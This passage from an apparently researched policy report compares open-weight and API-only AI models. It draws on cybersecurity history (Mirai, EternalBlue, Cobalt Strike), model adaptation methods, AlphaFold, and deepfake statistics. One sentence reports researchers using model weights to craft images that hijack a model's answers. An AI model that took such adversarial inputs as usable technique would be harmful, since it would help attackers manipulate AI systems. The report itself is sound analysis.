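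Online shopping and banking depend on encryption, but both were already growing under the export controls, so it is unclear how much lifting the controls helped. The controls also weakened security long after they ended. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak export-grade keys, which let attackers trick modern browsers into using them.

For years, encryption seemed to hinder the police very little. The Mercatus Center (2016), a free-market research group, counted 32,539 US wiretap orders from 2001 to 2014. Only 147 involved encryption, and officials failed to decipher 15. In 2024, according to U.S. Courts, officials encountered encryption in 608 state and federal wiretaps and could not read the messages in 533. In 2025, they could not read the messages in 217 of the 229 state wiretaps that U.S. Courts recorded as encrypted.

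PGP had been free for more than 20 years before these numbers rose, but most criminals, like most other people, didn't bother to use it. The increase came after phone makers and messaging companies began encrypting messages automatically, which suggests that the ease of using strong encryption affected police work more than its availability did. The figures also leave out cases in which investigators expected encryption and never asked for a wiretap.

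Hartel and van Wegberg (2021) analysed Dutch court cases in *Going dark?* and found that courts appeared to convict offenders who used end-to-end encryption as successfully as those who didn't. End-to-end encryption keeps messages unreadable even to the company that carries them. But prosecutors mostly bring cases they expect to win, and Hartel and van Wegberg could draw no conclusion about investigations. If encryption stopped the police from identifying a suspect, there would be no court case to analyse.

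### Free and restricted hacking tools

Companies hire security testers to break into their networks before criminals do. Two of the best-known tools for this work differ in who can get them. Metasploit is free and open-source, so anyone can download and change it. Cobalt Strike costs thousands of dollars a year, and its seller, Fortra, vets buyers.

Criminals use both Cobalt Strike, which is restricted, and Metasploit, which is free. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) counted command-and-control servers, the computers from which an intruder directs machines inside a victim's network. Among the servers linked to security testing tools, more than half ran Cobalt Strike and a little over 10% ran Metasploit. Some of these servers probably belonged to legitimate testers, and Recorded Future, which sells security intelligence, can count only the servers it detects.

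This doesn't mean that vetting causes misuse, since criminals may prefer Cobalt Strike because it is easy to use and hard to detect. But vetting didn't keep it from them, because customers run it on their own machines and its code leaked. Britain's National Crime Agency says criminals have favoured pirated copies since the mid-2010s, partly because the legal version comes with training guides and videos. Attackers used a pirated copy against Ireland's health service in 2021, and Microsoft reports that other attackers used pirated copies to try to infect about 1.5 million devices over two years.

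Fortra, Microsoft and a health-sector security group began a legal and technical campaign against pirated copies of Cobalt Strike in April 2023. In June 2024 the National Crime Agency coordinated a week of action against 690 instances of the software in 27 countries, and 593 were taken down by the end of the week. Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* reports that the number of unauthorised copies seen in use fell by 80% in two years.

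Fortra has an obvious interest in that figure, and Recorded Future's data suggest a smaller change. Cobalt Strike's share of the servers fell from about two-thirds in 2024 to just over half in 2025. Recorded Future attributes the fall partly to a slight decline in Cobalt Strike and partly to tracking more tools, which would lower the share even if the number of Cobalt Strike servers stayed the same. Its count also includes licensed copies and covers a shorter period than Fortra's, so both could be right.

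The campaign was possible because Fortra owns Cobalt Strike and using a pirated copy is illegal, whatever the user does with it. Fortra can therefore ask a hosting company to remove a pirated copy without first proving an attack. Metasploit's licence lets anyone run it, so its owner cannot do the same. An AI developer with a restrictive licence could similarly act against hosts that serve its model without permission.

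Criminals who lose access to Cobalt Strike can also switch to other tools. Most of the 20 leading tools in Recorded Future's count are at least partly open-source, and several of the smaller ones gained share in 2025. AsyncRAT, an open-source program for controlling other people's computers, accounted for 35% of the servers in its category. Recorded Future adds that published code can make such programs easier to detect, because defenders can study it too.

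### Mirai

A botnet is a network of hijacked devices that its operator can use to flood a website with traffic until the site fails. The Mirai botnet appeared in August 2016 and spread through home routers and internet-connected cameras that still had their factory passwords. At first its three creators kept the code to themselves. In September a Mirai attack hit the website of the journalist Brian Krebs with 623 gigabits of traffic a second. It was among the largest attacks then on record. On 30 September one of the creators published the source code on a hackers' forum.

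*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues) tracks the use of Mirai after its code was published, up to the end of February 2017. It identifies 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure, which suggests many separate operators, and records 15,194 attacks. One botnet disrupted the internet company Dyn on 21 October 2016, along with sites including Amazon, Netflix and Twitter. By one measure that botnet became the largest of the 33, though its operators showed no sign of having improved the published code.

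Publication increased the number of operators much more than the number of infected devices. The number of infected devices mostly stayed between 200,000 and 300,000 until late November, probably because the operators were competing for the same vulnerable devices. Mirai also shut down rival malware on the machines it infected. The total then jumped to 600,000 after someone found a new way into home routers, including those of Deutsche Telekom. The company could update its routers automatically and fixed them quickly. By the end of February the total was down to about 100,000.

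Most owners of infected cameras have no such help. Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* explains that the faults are often in software that came with a device's chips, and only the manufacturer can replace that software. In July 2026, Censys, which sells internet scan data, found over 500,000 machines still running a web server that its developers abandoned in 2005.

Mirai's descendants have therefore lasted a decade. Pulsedive's *The Operations of the Swarm* cites a 2023 study that found 116 branches of the code in more than 21,000 samples. It also reports that one recent descendant produced an attack of 31.4 terabits a second, about 50 times the size of the one on Krebs. Some operators rent out their botnets, and *From Mirai to Gorilla*, by Weyns, Ferrero and colleagues, describes services that let customers with minimal technical skill launch large attacks.

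In March 2026 the US, Canadian and German authorities acted against four botnets that had infected more than three million devices, as Krebs on Security (2026) reported. One of them was Aisuru, a descendant of Mirai. Only 9% of its known control addresses stayed active after the takedown, according to Censys, but within four months its reported infrastructure was more than twice as large as before. (That comparison uses reports from volunteers, so it is a rough guide.)

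Some of this would have happened without the leak. Mirai was developed from older malware, and other people could have thought of trying factory passwords. The leak also helped defenders, because Antonakakis and colleagues used the published code to work out how to measure the botnet. But defenders could do little with that knowledge to protect devices that nobody could update, while the leak let people run Mirai who could not have written it.

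### EternalBlue

The US National Security Agency (NSA) found a flaw in Windows, built a tool called EternalBlue to exploit it, and at first kept both secret. According to former officials who spoke to The Washington Post, the agency used the tool for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw. This secrecy kept criminals from using EternalBlue, but it also left Windows users exposed to anyone else who found the flaw.

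The secrecy failed in 2017. Microsoft released a patch in March, reportedly after the NSA warned it that someone had stolen EternalBlue. In April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in ready-to-use form. In May the WannaCry attack used it to lock more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and hospitals in England had to cancel thousands of appointments. NotPetya followed in June, starting in Ukraine and spreading through multinational companies. The White House later estimated NotPetya's damage at $10 billion. The US and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya.

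Many of WannaCry's victims hadn't installed a patch released two months before the attack. If the NSA had disclosed the flaw earlier, it would have lost a source of intelligence, but people would have had years to update their computers instead of weeks. NotPetya could also infect patched computers by stealing passwords, using code based on Mimikatz, a tool that a French programmer had released publicly. Because NotPetya combined a leaked secret with an open tool, its $10 billion in damage can't be attributed to either one alone.

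Similarly, a closed developer would have no more control over a stolen copy of its AI weights than over weights it had published.

### Publishing software flaws

People who find a flaw in software can tell everyone, tell only the vendor, or keep quiet. Many now tell the vendor first and publish later, often after a fixed deadline. Publishing the flaw informs attackers, but it also pressures the vendor and alerts users that they need to act.

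Economists have found evidence that disclosing software flaws both speeds up patches and helps attackers. Ashish Arora and colleagues reported in 2010 that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham found in 2015 that attacks began sooner and reached more targets when people disclosed a flaw in full than when they first told a limited group. The total volume of attacks was about the same in both cases.

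Keeping a software flaw secret can limit attacks, but it can also let them continue unnoticed if attackers already know about the flaw. In 2012, Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş used data from 11 million computers to study 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before they were made public. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, mostly against few targets. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose as much as 100,000-fold.

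Recorded Future's *H1 2025 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* found that 42% of the 161 newly disclosed flaws under attack in the first half of 2025 had a public demonstration of how to exploit them. Attackers exploited the other 58% without one, but public demonstrations may still make attacks more likely. If only 10% of all flaws have a demonstration, for example, then those flaws come under attack far more often than the rest. However, some of the demonstrations may have appeared after the attacks began.

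A simple calculation shows why the speed of repair matters so much. Suppose a flaw affects a million machines that will stay in use for 60 months, and that owners fix a fraction r of the remaining vulnerable machines each month after publication. The total exposure, in millions of machine-months, is:

1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + ... + (1 − r)⁵⁹ = (1 − (1 − r)⁶⁰) / r

The total is about 2 if owners fix half of the remaining machines each month, and about 45 if they fix only 1%, as might happen with cameras that people replace but never update.

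Suppose that nobody publishes or fixes the flaw, but a fraction q of attackers already know about it. Weighting each month of exposure by the fraction of attackers who can exploit the flaw gives a total of 60q. Publishing is then better for the quickly repaired machines if q is more than about 3% (2/60), but for the cameras only if q is more than about 75% (45/60). The model leaves out many things, such as vendors that fix a flaw quietly and attackers who learn about it later, but the thresholds are far enough apart that a gap would remain even with considerable error.

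Disclosure also had mixed results in January 2026, when the security firm Synthient published the weakness that was helping the Kimwolf botnet, an offshoot of Aisuru, to spread. Krebs on Security reports that the disclosure slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but several other botnets then copied its method and competed for the same devices.

### When openness helped defenders more

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warn AI researchers against assuming that what works for software flaws will work for AI. As with Anderson's result, much depends on whether defenders can fix the flaws they find. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast software, where patches are often easy to make and distribute, with the master-key systems used in many large buildings. When a security researcher published a weakness in these systems in 2003, the only complete remedy was to replace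 the locks in each building.

They think AI misuse often resembles the locks, because it exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used an artificial copy of a chief executive's voice to deceive someone over the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which nobody can patch. Software that detects fake voices might help, but companies would have to monitor ordinary calls and put up with false alarms. Attackers can also learn to evade detectors. The developers of Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, found that after they removed the articles their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect.

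Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do more to help misuse than to prevent it in "a significant fraction of cases". They base this on reasoning and examples rather than measurements, and they leave out the other benefits of publication, which they believe are usually large. They are also somewhat optimistic about software, since WannaCry spread even though a free patch existed.

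The historical cases fit fairly well with the view that openness helps defenders most when someone can fix the weakness and deliver the fix without relying on millions of individual owners. Deutsche Telekom could do this for its routers, while the makers of many cameras could not or did not. Encryption needed even less coordination, because its users protected themselves.

The harm also depended on the skills and knowledge attackers already had. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication helps people who are skilled enough to use a discovery but not to make it themselves. Many of the operators who copied Mirai probably belonged to this group, and its published code helped them a great deal. A government with its own expert hackers would have gained little from the same code. Similarly, publishing a flaw that attackers are already exploiting does less harm than publishing one that nobody else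 has found.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers should ask what decision they want the whole field to make, rather than excuse a publication because someone else will soon publish the same thing. This test is stricter than marginal risk and avoids the problem of the moving baseline.

Control worked best when a tool's owner could still enforce it after the tool had spread. Fortra still had legal rights over stolen copies of Cobalt Strike, and the campaign it joined took down hundreds of servers. The NSA had no comparable power over EternalBlue, and US export rules had little effect on PGP once people abroad had copies.

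## What has been built on downloadable models and on APIs

The products and research that people have built with each form of access give some idea of how many valuable uses of AI an API rules out, a question that the studies of earlier technologies left open.

### What people do with the weights

Some people need a model that works offline. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the organisation's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, describes East African farmers who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on their phones with no signal, which an API couldn't provide. But Mozilla campaigns for openness, and Krikorian's other examples are weaker evidence for publishing weights. A Swiss consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers, which adds to the supply of open models but doesn't show what people build on them. A New Zealand broadcaster makes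 Māori speech models under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them, which is closer to controlled access.

Small machines can run fairly large models if someone compresses the weights first. A model with 7 billion weights takes 14 gigabytes at two bytes each. One common method splits the weights into groups of 32, stores a 16-bit scale for each group, and rounds each weight to one of 16 levels, which four bits can encode. A group needs 32 × 4 + 16 = 144 bits, or 4.5 bits per weight, so the whole model takes about 3.9 gigabytes. That fits in an ordinary laptop's memory, and the answers are usually only slightly worse than the original model's.

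Retraining all of a model's weights takes much more memory than running it. In 2021 Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft published LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction. It replaces a table of weights, W, with:

W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, B might have 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A might have 8 rows and 4,096 columns. W then contains about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together contain 65,536, about 0.4% as many. A hobbyist can often train the correction on one graphics card and share it as a small file. API providers can use the same method to fine-tune models for their customers.

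People can also merge models. If two models started from the same original, averaging their corresponding weights sometimes gives a model with the skills of both, without further training. In 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI merged a Japanese language model with two maths models, using an automated search to decide how much of each to keep. The best of the three source models solved 30% of a set of maths problems in Japanese, and the merged model solved 52%. Sakana could do this without asking the source models' developers to cooperate.

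Researchers who have a model's weights can read its intermediate calculations and work out exactly how a small change in the input would change the output. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) describes a team that used this information to design images that controlled a model's answers more than 80% of the time. The result can help developers make models more robust, but also help attackers write better attacks.

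### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023, and gave the weights to researchers who applied. Someone leaked them on 3 March. Björkegren (2026) writes in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* that Meta at first fought to take the copies down, but that July published the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

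A week after the leak, the Bulgarian programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program that ran the smallest LLaMA model on a MacBook by storing each weight in about four bits. Within days, people had it running very slowly on a phone and on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer that costs less than $100. Meta had intended LLaMA for research, and most of these people could only have got the weights from the leak. The program is now used with newer models as well. In the documentation for its Qwen models, Alibaba directs users to llama.cpp and to Ollama and LM Studio, two programs that use llama.cpp and are easier to use.

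Alpaca, which a Stanford team released on 13 March, is a more complicated case. LLaMA could continue a text but was poor at following instructions. The team gave one of OpenAI's hosted models 175 examples of instructions and answers and had it write 52,000 more, for less than $500. They then fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA model on these for less than $100. When the five student authors compared answers without knowing which model had written them, they preferred Alpaca's 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times. (It was a small test, and Alpaca often made things up. Stanford soon took its public demonstration offline.)

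Academics could apply to Meta for the LLaMA weights, so Alpaca probably didn't depend on the March 2023 leak, though people often list it among the leak's results. It did depend on a closed model's API for its training data. The leak mattered more for a version of Alpaca that the programmer Eric Wang published later that month. It used LoRA to repeat the training in hours on a single consumer graphics card, and anyone with the leaked weights could try it.

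The leak is the closest thing to a natural experiment in the early history of open language models, because access widened suddenly, on a date Meta didn't choose, while the model stayed the same. The speed of the response is good evidence that the leak caused at least the first wave of hobbyist work, but much weaker evidence of the size of the long-run effect. Interest in language models was already rising after ChatGPT appeared three months earlier, and Llama 2 soon gave everyone a legal alternative.

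### Add-ons for image models

Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions, came out as a free download in August 2022. OpenAI's competing model, DALL-E 2, was then available only through a hosted service with a waiting list.

Three days after Stable Diffusion's release, researchers at Google and Boston University described DreamBooth, a way to fine-tune an image model on three to five photographs of a particular dog, handbag or person so that it can generate new pictures of that subject. The training links the subject to a rare word. If the subject is a dog, the training also includes ordinary dog pictures generated by the model itself, so that it can still produce other dogs. The researchers developed DreamBooth on Imagen, a model Google kept private. Within weeks, outsiders had adapted the method to Stable Diffusion, and by the end of the year people were paying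 phone apps for stylised portraits of themselves. Others used DreamBooth to make sexual images of people without their consent.

Large companies invented both DreamBooth and LoRA on closed models and published the ideas. Microsoft's researchers tested LoRA on GPT-3, which the public couldn't download, and hobbyists later applied it to Stable Diffusion and LLaMA. Open weights let thousands of other people use the two methods, but counting everything made with them as a benefit of open weights would give too little credit to open research papers.

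ControlNet did come from outside the big companies. Lvmin Zhang, Anyi Rao and Maneesh Agrawala at Stanford released it in February 2023 to solve a common problem, which is that words are a poor way to specify a pose or the outline of a building. ControlNet lets the user supply a sketch, a stick figure or a depth map as well. It freezes the original model and trains a copy of part of it to read the sketch. Connecting layers, whose weights all start at zero, add the copy's output to the original's:

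output = original(x) + zero layer(copy(x + zero layer(sketch)))

At the start of training, the added term is exactly zero, so the combined model works as well as the original. Training then strengthens the connection only as far as it helps. This protects what the original model learned from a huge collection of pictures, even if the new training set is small.

An API customer couldn't have built ControlNet, because it feeds into the model's intermediate layers. The model's owner could have, and hosted services later added similar features. In March 2024, about a year after ControlNet, Adobe gave its Firefly service a way to copy the structure of a reference picture. ControlNet is better evidence that access to weights leads to new inventions than a large count of derivatives is, because it is clear why outside developers needed the weights, but it doesn't show how many such inventions there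 are. AI World reports that image and video tools are a major source of downloads from Hugging Face. These include ComfyUI, a program for chaining image models and add-ons together, and ByteDance's AnimateDiff-Lightning, which makes short animations.

### Products that began on an API

OpenAI opened GPT-3's API to selected developers from a waiting list in June 2020. Developers needed OpenAI's approval before launching a product. By March 2021, OpenAI counted more than 300 applications using the API, which together produced 4.5 billion words a day. In November 2021, it dropped the waiting list in the countries it served. We can't tell from these numbers how much innovation the review prevented, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many ideas it turned down or how many developers never applied.

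In July 2020, soon after GPT-3's release, the developer Sharif Shameem showed it writing the code for a web page from a description in plain English. This was surprising because OpenAI hadn't trained it specifically to program. OpenAI's researchers had noticed the same ability and trained a version called Codex on public code. On a set of short Python problems, Codex solved 28.8% on the first attempt and GPT-3 solved none. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, worked with OpenAI to turn Codex into Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. GitHub previewed Copilot in June 2021.

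Unlike most of these products, Copilot has been tested in a randomised experiment. Sida Peng and colleagues, mostly from Microsoft and GitHub, asked 95 programmers to write a simple web server. Those with Copilot finished 55.8% faster, so Copilot caused the speedup, at least on that task. The experiment doesn't show whether keeping the model closed helped or hindered the invention of Copilot. GitHub also wasn't a typical API customer, since its owner, Microsoft, had invested in OpenAI and licensed GPT-3.

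AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that can respond to anything the player types, has used both forms of access. Nick Walton, then a student at Brigham Young University, built it in 2019 by fine-tuning GPT-2, OpenAI's downloadable model. In 2020 Walton's company, Latitude, moved the paid version to GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, and the stories became much better. In April 2021, after OpenAI found that some players were generating sexual stories about children, Latitude added a filter and began reviewing flagged stories. Players complained that the filter blocked innocent stories and that employees could read private ones. That June a rival, NovelAI, launched on open-weight models from the volunteer group EleutherAI. Some of them moved to it, and players who wanted the banned material could do so too.

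OpenAI also cut off a use that was harder to judge. Project December, by the game designer Jason Rohrer, let people design their own chatbots, and one man used it to imitate his dead fiancée. OpenAI wanted Rohrer to filter and monitor the conversations. He refused and lost access to OpenAI's models in 2021, but continued the project with others. Some people found such conversations comforting, and others thought them dangerous for the bereaved. A reviewer can't easily tell who is right before anyone has tried the product.

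The most valuable products built on APIs so far are coding tools and agents, which are programs that let a model take a series of actions, such as editing files and running tests. Cursor, a code editor that relied heavily on hosted models from Anthropic and OpenAI, passed $500 million in annualised revenue in 2025. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, say coding and agent tasks lifted Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. They think open-weight models became good enough for many of these tasks only in the summer of 2026, with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. For more than a year, developers who wanted a capable agent generally did better with limited access to a strong model than with full control of a weaker one. This fits Boudreau's finding that granting access to handheld computer systems mattered much more than giving up control of them.

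Outsiders can also invent a good deal around a model they can't alter. OpenClaw, a free program that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger wrote in late 2025, lets people give an agent instructions through ordinary messaging apps. Many users connected it to Claude or another hosted model. Anthropic made Claude Code for programmers, but customers soon began using it for other work, such as organising files and preparing presentations. In January 2026 Anthropic launched a version for people who don't program.

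Dependence on the provider has caused problems here too. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than a week's notice, amid reports that OpenAI was going to buy Windsurf, a rival of Cursor. Windsurf had to send its customers to other models or other sellers of Claude.

### Counting derivatives

Hugging Face lets anyone who uploads a model name the one it came from, which makes derivative models easy to count. Constellation Research, an analyst firm, quotes Hugging Face's August 2026 report as counting 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen, with 180 to 210 new ones a day. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), which covers the platform's next report, puts the total above 170,000 by the end of November. Alibaba's own figure was more than 300,000 in August, according to Fortune (2026). TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* notes that this is about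 twice Hugging Face's count. Some of the difference could be real, since Alibaba also runs its own download site, but the company has an obvious interest in the higher number.

A derivative may be a new medical model or another compressed copy of an existing chatbot. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) examined the download history of 851,000 models and found a layer of intermediaries who mainly make other people's models more efficient or adapt them for artistic purposes. One such intermediary, Unsloth, publishes compressed and ready-to-fine-tune versions of models, and was the third-largest source of derivatives in Hugging Face's August count. This work is useful, but not all of the 170,000 derivatives are new inventions.

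*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) uses a stricter count that excludes derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies that only convert a model for local use. Qwen accounted for 69% of the remaining new derivatives in February 2026, up from 1% in January 2024, though even this filter let through a burst of spam in June 2024. Because the figure is a share, it shows that developers switched from Meta's Llama and other models to Qwen. It doesn't show that Qwen's release caused the work, since many of these developers would presumably have adapted another open model without it.

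Few models on Hugging Face are downloaded often. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* reports from the August data that 85.6% had been downloaded fewer than 200 times, while 1.5% received 99.2% of all downloads. If Qwen's 151,448 derivatives followed the same pattern, only about 22,000 would have reached 200 downloads.

Lambert and Brand explain that Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files as a download, including repeated requests from automated tests. A company that copies a model to its own servers and provides it to a million customers may count only once. Among models of known size, those with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of historical downloads. Many of these small models are probably components that sort or search text rather than rivals to ChatGPT, because when Lambert and Brand exclude such components, models with 7 to 9 billion weights account for a third of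 downloads.

Nobody has a comparable count of the products that people have built on APIs, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their customers' applications.

### Research that needs weights

Published research is easier to study, because researchers have to explain their methods. Miller and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), searched for highly cited papers that mentioned any of eight open model families, from GPT-2 to Llama 3. Of the roughly 550 they reviewed, 258 described work that required a model's weights. About 67% of these involved fine-tuning a model, 27% examining its internals and 27% compressing it. Smaller shares involved modifying a model in other ways, continuing its general training, combining it with another model or measuring how it ran on different hardware.

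They then looked at 137 papers that used closed models. Nearly all of these involved only sending prompts and studying the replies. None in the main closed-model sample involved fine-tuning, so the researchers searched separately and found eight papers that did, all through OpenAI's API.

The difference comes partly from how the study selected papers. It excluded any that only prompted an open model, so every open-model paper in the final sample does more than prompting. The study can't show what share of AI research needs weights, but it gives examples of the kinds that do. A team at Ohio State University fine-tuned several open models on chemistry data, and one of them beat GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on many chemistry tasks. In 2021, a Stanford team used GPT-2 to develop prefix-tuning, a less resource-intensive way to adapt models, and their paper has more than 4,000 citations.

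Miller and colleagues also note that API providers could allow much more than they do, including close study of a model's internals. Providers hold back mainly because they fear exposing trade secrets and losing revenue. So part of the apparent benefit of open weights comes from commercial decisions about APIs, and it would shrink if providers loosened their terms.

More recent numbers support this. According to 凤凰网, Hugging Face found that at the latest editions of three leading AI conferences, papers using only open-weight models outnumbered papers using only closed ones by three to one. Cost may explain some of this, as may the need to repeat experiments after a provider retires a model. The count doesn't show how many of the open-weight papers would have been impossible with an API.

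Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, studied r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines. They used software to group more than 50,000 posts by topic and then closely read a sample of discussions from March 2023 to January 2025. Members said they used open models for privacy, reliability, freedom from refusals and the pleasure of experimenting. They complained that open models were hard to learn to use and performed worse than closed ones, for example in languages other than English.

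The forum's members have already chosen open models or are seriously considering them, and one researcher coded all the comments. The study is therefore better evidence of what these users value than of how common they are. Many of their reasons for choosing open models have little to do with novelty. Someone who runs a chatbot at home to keep a diary private benefits from having the weights, even if a hosted chatbot could produce the same result.

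### Prices and market shares

Open weights can also help people who never download them, by lowering prices. Björkegren cites two economic studies, one by Mert Demirer and colleagues and one by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, which found that open-weight models cost 70 to 90% less than closed models of similar ability. Nagle and Yue estimated in 2025 that closed models still handled about 80% of the traffic they studied, and that customers could save roughly $25 billion a year by switching wherever an open model was both better and cheaper. The savings estimate is too high if customers have good reasons to stay with closed models, such as reliability or trust in the provider. Nagle advises the Linux Foundation, which supports open models.

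Demirer and colleagues found that the share of open models in one marketplace rises and falls with their price and ability relative to closed ones. This is closer to causal evidence than a market share measured once, because it tracks the same market as conditions change. It suggests that open models put some pressure on closed providers' prices, although other changes at the same time, such as the launch of a popular application, could also have affected the share.

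Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports figures from Vercel, which routes developers' requests to many different models. Open-weight models handled 11% of Vercel's tokens in April 2026, 29% in June and 62% on 22 August. In June they accounted for less than 4% of spending, so customers paid on average about ten times as much per token for closed models (96/71 divided by 4/29), presumably in part because they used closed models for their hardest tasks.

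On a software engineering test that 凤凰网 describes, the open-weight GLM-5.3 solved 69% of the tasks at an average cost of $3.99 per task, or about $5.80 per task solved. Claude Fable 5 solved 70% at $13.41 per task, or about $19.20 per task solved. On a test of scientific work, the closed GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, while most of the open models scored below 10%. Cheap open models may therefore make many software experiments affordable but be of little help with the hardest research.

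It is hard to say how many of these customers need weights rather than low prices. Fireworks, a hosting firm, told Constellation Research that more than 95% of its traffic goes to models specialised on customers' own data. This is limited evidence that businesses in general value the freedom to alter a model, because Fireworks sells that service and attracts customers who want it. Fine-tuning through a closed API might have satisfied some of them.

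In December 2025 the marketplace OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz published a study of 100 trillion tokens of traffic. More than half of the tokens that open models handled were for role-play and storytelling, with programming a distant second. OpenRouter's customers aren't typical, and coding agents have changed the mix since, but the finding fits the history of AI Dungeon and the forum members' dislike of refusals. Token counts are also a poor measure of social value, since a long fantasy game may use more tokens than a medical study.

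To gauge the economic importance of open models, Björkegren examined how long-term US government bond yields moved around 23 open and 24 closed releases between late 2022 and 2025. These yields are the returns that investors demand for lending over many years, and they partly reflect what investors expect of the economy. From 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after, yields typically fell by about 0.1 percentage points around closed releases and rose by about the same amount around open ones.

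Investors may have expected open models to spread the gains differently or to lead more companies to borrow and invest. But Björkegren warns that the sample is small, that in some tests the rise around open releases is hard to distinguish from the general trend, and that companies may have happened to release the two kinds of model under different market conditions. The result would be causal only if release dates were unrelated to everything else that moves bond yields, and even then it would measure investors' beliefs rather than what anyone built.

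### AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3

The closest thing to a matched comparison comes from biology, where Google DeepMind made two successive models and released them differently. Proteins are chains of smaller molecules that fold into complicated shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does. Finding one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the sequence of molecules in the chain, often nearly as accurately as an experiment.

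DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's code and weights in July 2021. DeepMind had trained the model on single proteins, but within days biologists discovered that they could also use it to predict how two proteins fit together by entering them as a single chain with a gap in the middle. DeepMind released its own version for groups of proteins that October. Another group outside DeepMind made ColabFold, which replaced the slowest step, a search for related proteins, with a search about 40 to 60 times faster. ColabFold runs in a web browser, so biologists could use it without buying hardware or installing anything.

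BindCraft, which Martin Pacesa and colleagues released in 2024, uses AlphaFold 2 to design proteins that bind to a chosen target, such as a protein on the surface of a cell. It starts with a random sequence, has the model predict how well the resulting protein would bind to the target, calculates which changes to the sequence would improve the prediction, adjusts the sequence and repeats. In laboratory tests on a dozen targets, between 10% and 100% of the designs for each target worked. BindCraft needs the model's weights to calculate the changes, because an ordinary API returns only the prediction.

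Much of AlphaFold 2's benefit didn't depend on publishing the weights. DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute put predicted protein shapes in a free database, which grew to cover more than 200 million proteins in 2022. Biologists can look up a protein's shape there, and DeepMind could have published the database while keeping the model private. An analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, which DeepMind has publicised, found that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. The analysis doesn't separate the effect of the weights from that of the database, and productive researchers may have been quicker to adopt both.

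AlphaFold 3, announced in May 2024, can also predict how proteins interact with DNA and small molecules, which include most drugs. This time DeepMind offered a free web server and a written description of the method, but no code or weights. The server allowed ten predictions a day at first, banned commercial use and accepted only a fixed list of small molecules, so nobody could use it to test a new drug candidate. DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs designs drugs with AlphaFold 3, so it had a commercial reason to want these limits. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter protesting that they couldn't check or build on the work. In November 2024 DeepMind published the code and let academics apply for the weights, still for non-commercial use only.

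Other groups started to copy AlphaFold 3 within months of DeepMind's announcement in May 2024. Baidu released HelixFold3 in August, and the start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1 in September. In November a team at MIT published Boltz-1, which came close to AlphaFold 3's accuracy and which anyone, including a drug company, could use and modify. In June 2025 the same team released Boltz-2, which, unlike AlphaFold 3, also estimates how strongly a potential drug binds to its target.

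Restricting AlphaFold 3 seems to have delayed both the open study and the commercial use of such models by about four to six months. It also made several teams spend money repeating work that DeepMind had already done. But these teams also gave biologists a choice of models and at least one new ability. If DeepMind had published everything in May, those teams might have reached Boltz-2 sooner by starting from AlphaFold 3, or they might never have learned to train such a model themselves.

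Two models aren't enough to separate the effect of access from everything else that changed. AlphaFold 2 was a sudden breakthrough with few good alternatives, but by the time AlphaFold 3 arrived, many researchers had spent three years learning from AlphaFold 2's code. That openness probably helped rivals catch up with AlphaFold 3 so quickly. They could also train on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures that biologists have contributed to since 1971. By contrast, developers who want to reproduce a leading language model need far more computing power, and much of the data they would need is private.

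## Sexual deepfakes from downloadable and hosted image models

DreamBooth and similar methods let people adapt an open-weight image model to a new subject, and many people have used these methods to make sexual pictures of real people. Others have made such pictures with hosted models. Researchers can study this harm better than most AI misuse because many of the images become public. They can collect publicly posted images from hosted models, count the adapted models that people share, and examine what child protection hotlines find.

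### Child abuse imagery

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse imagery online and works to remove it. According to its report *Harm without limits* (2026), its analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos of such abuse in 2025. The number of videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443. Analysts placed 65% of these videos in Category A, the most severe class in British law, compared with 43% of the criminal videos made without AI. Girls appeared in 97% of the AI images for which analysts recorded the child's sex.

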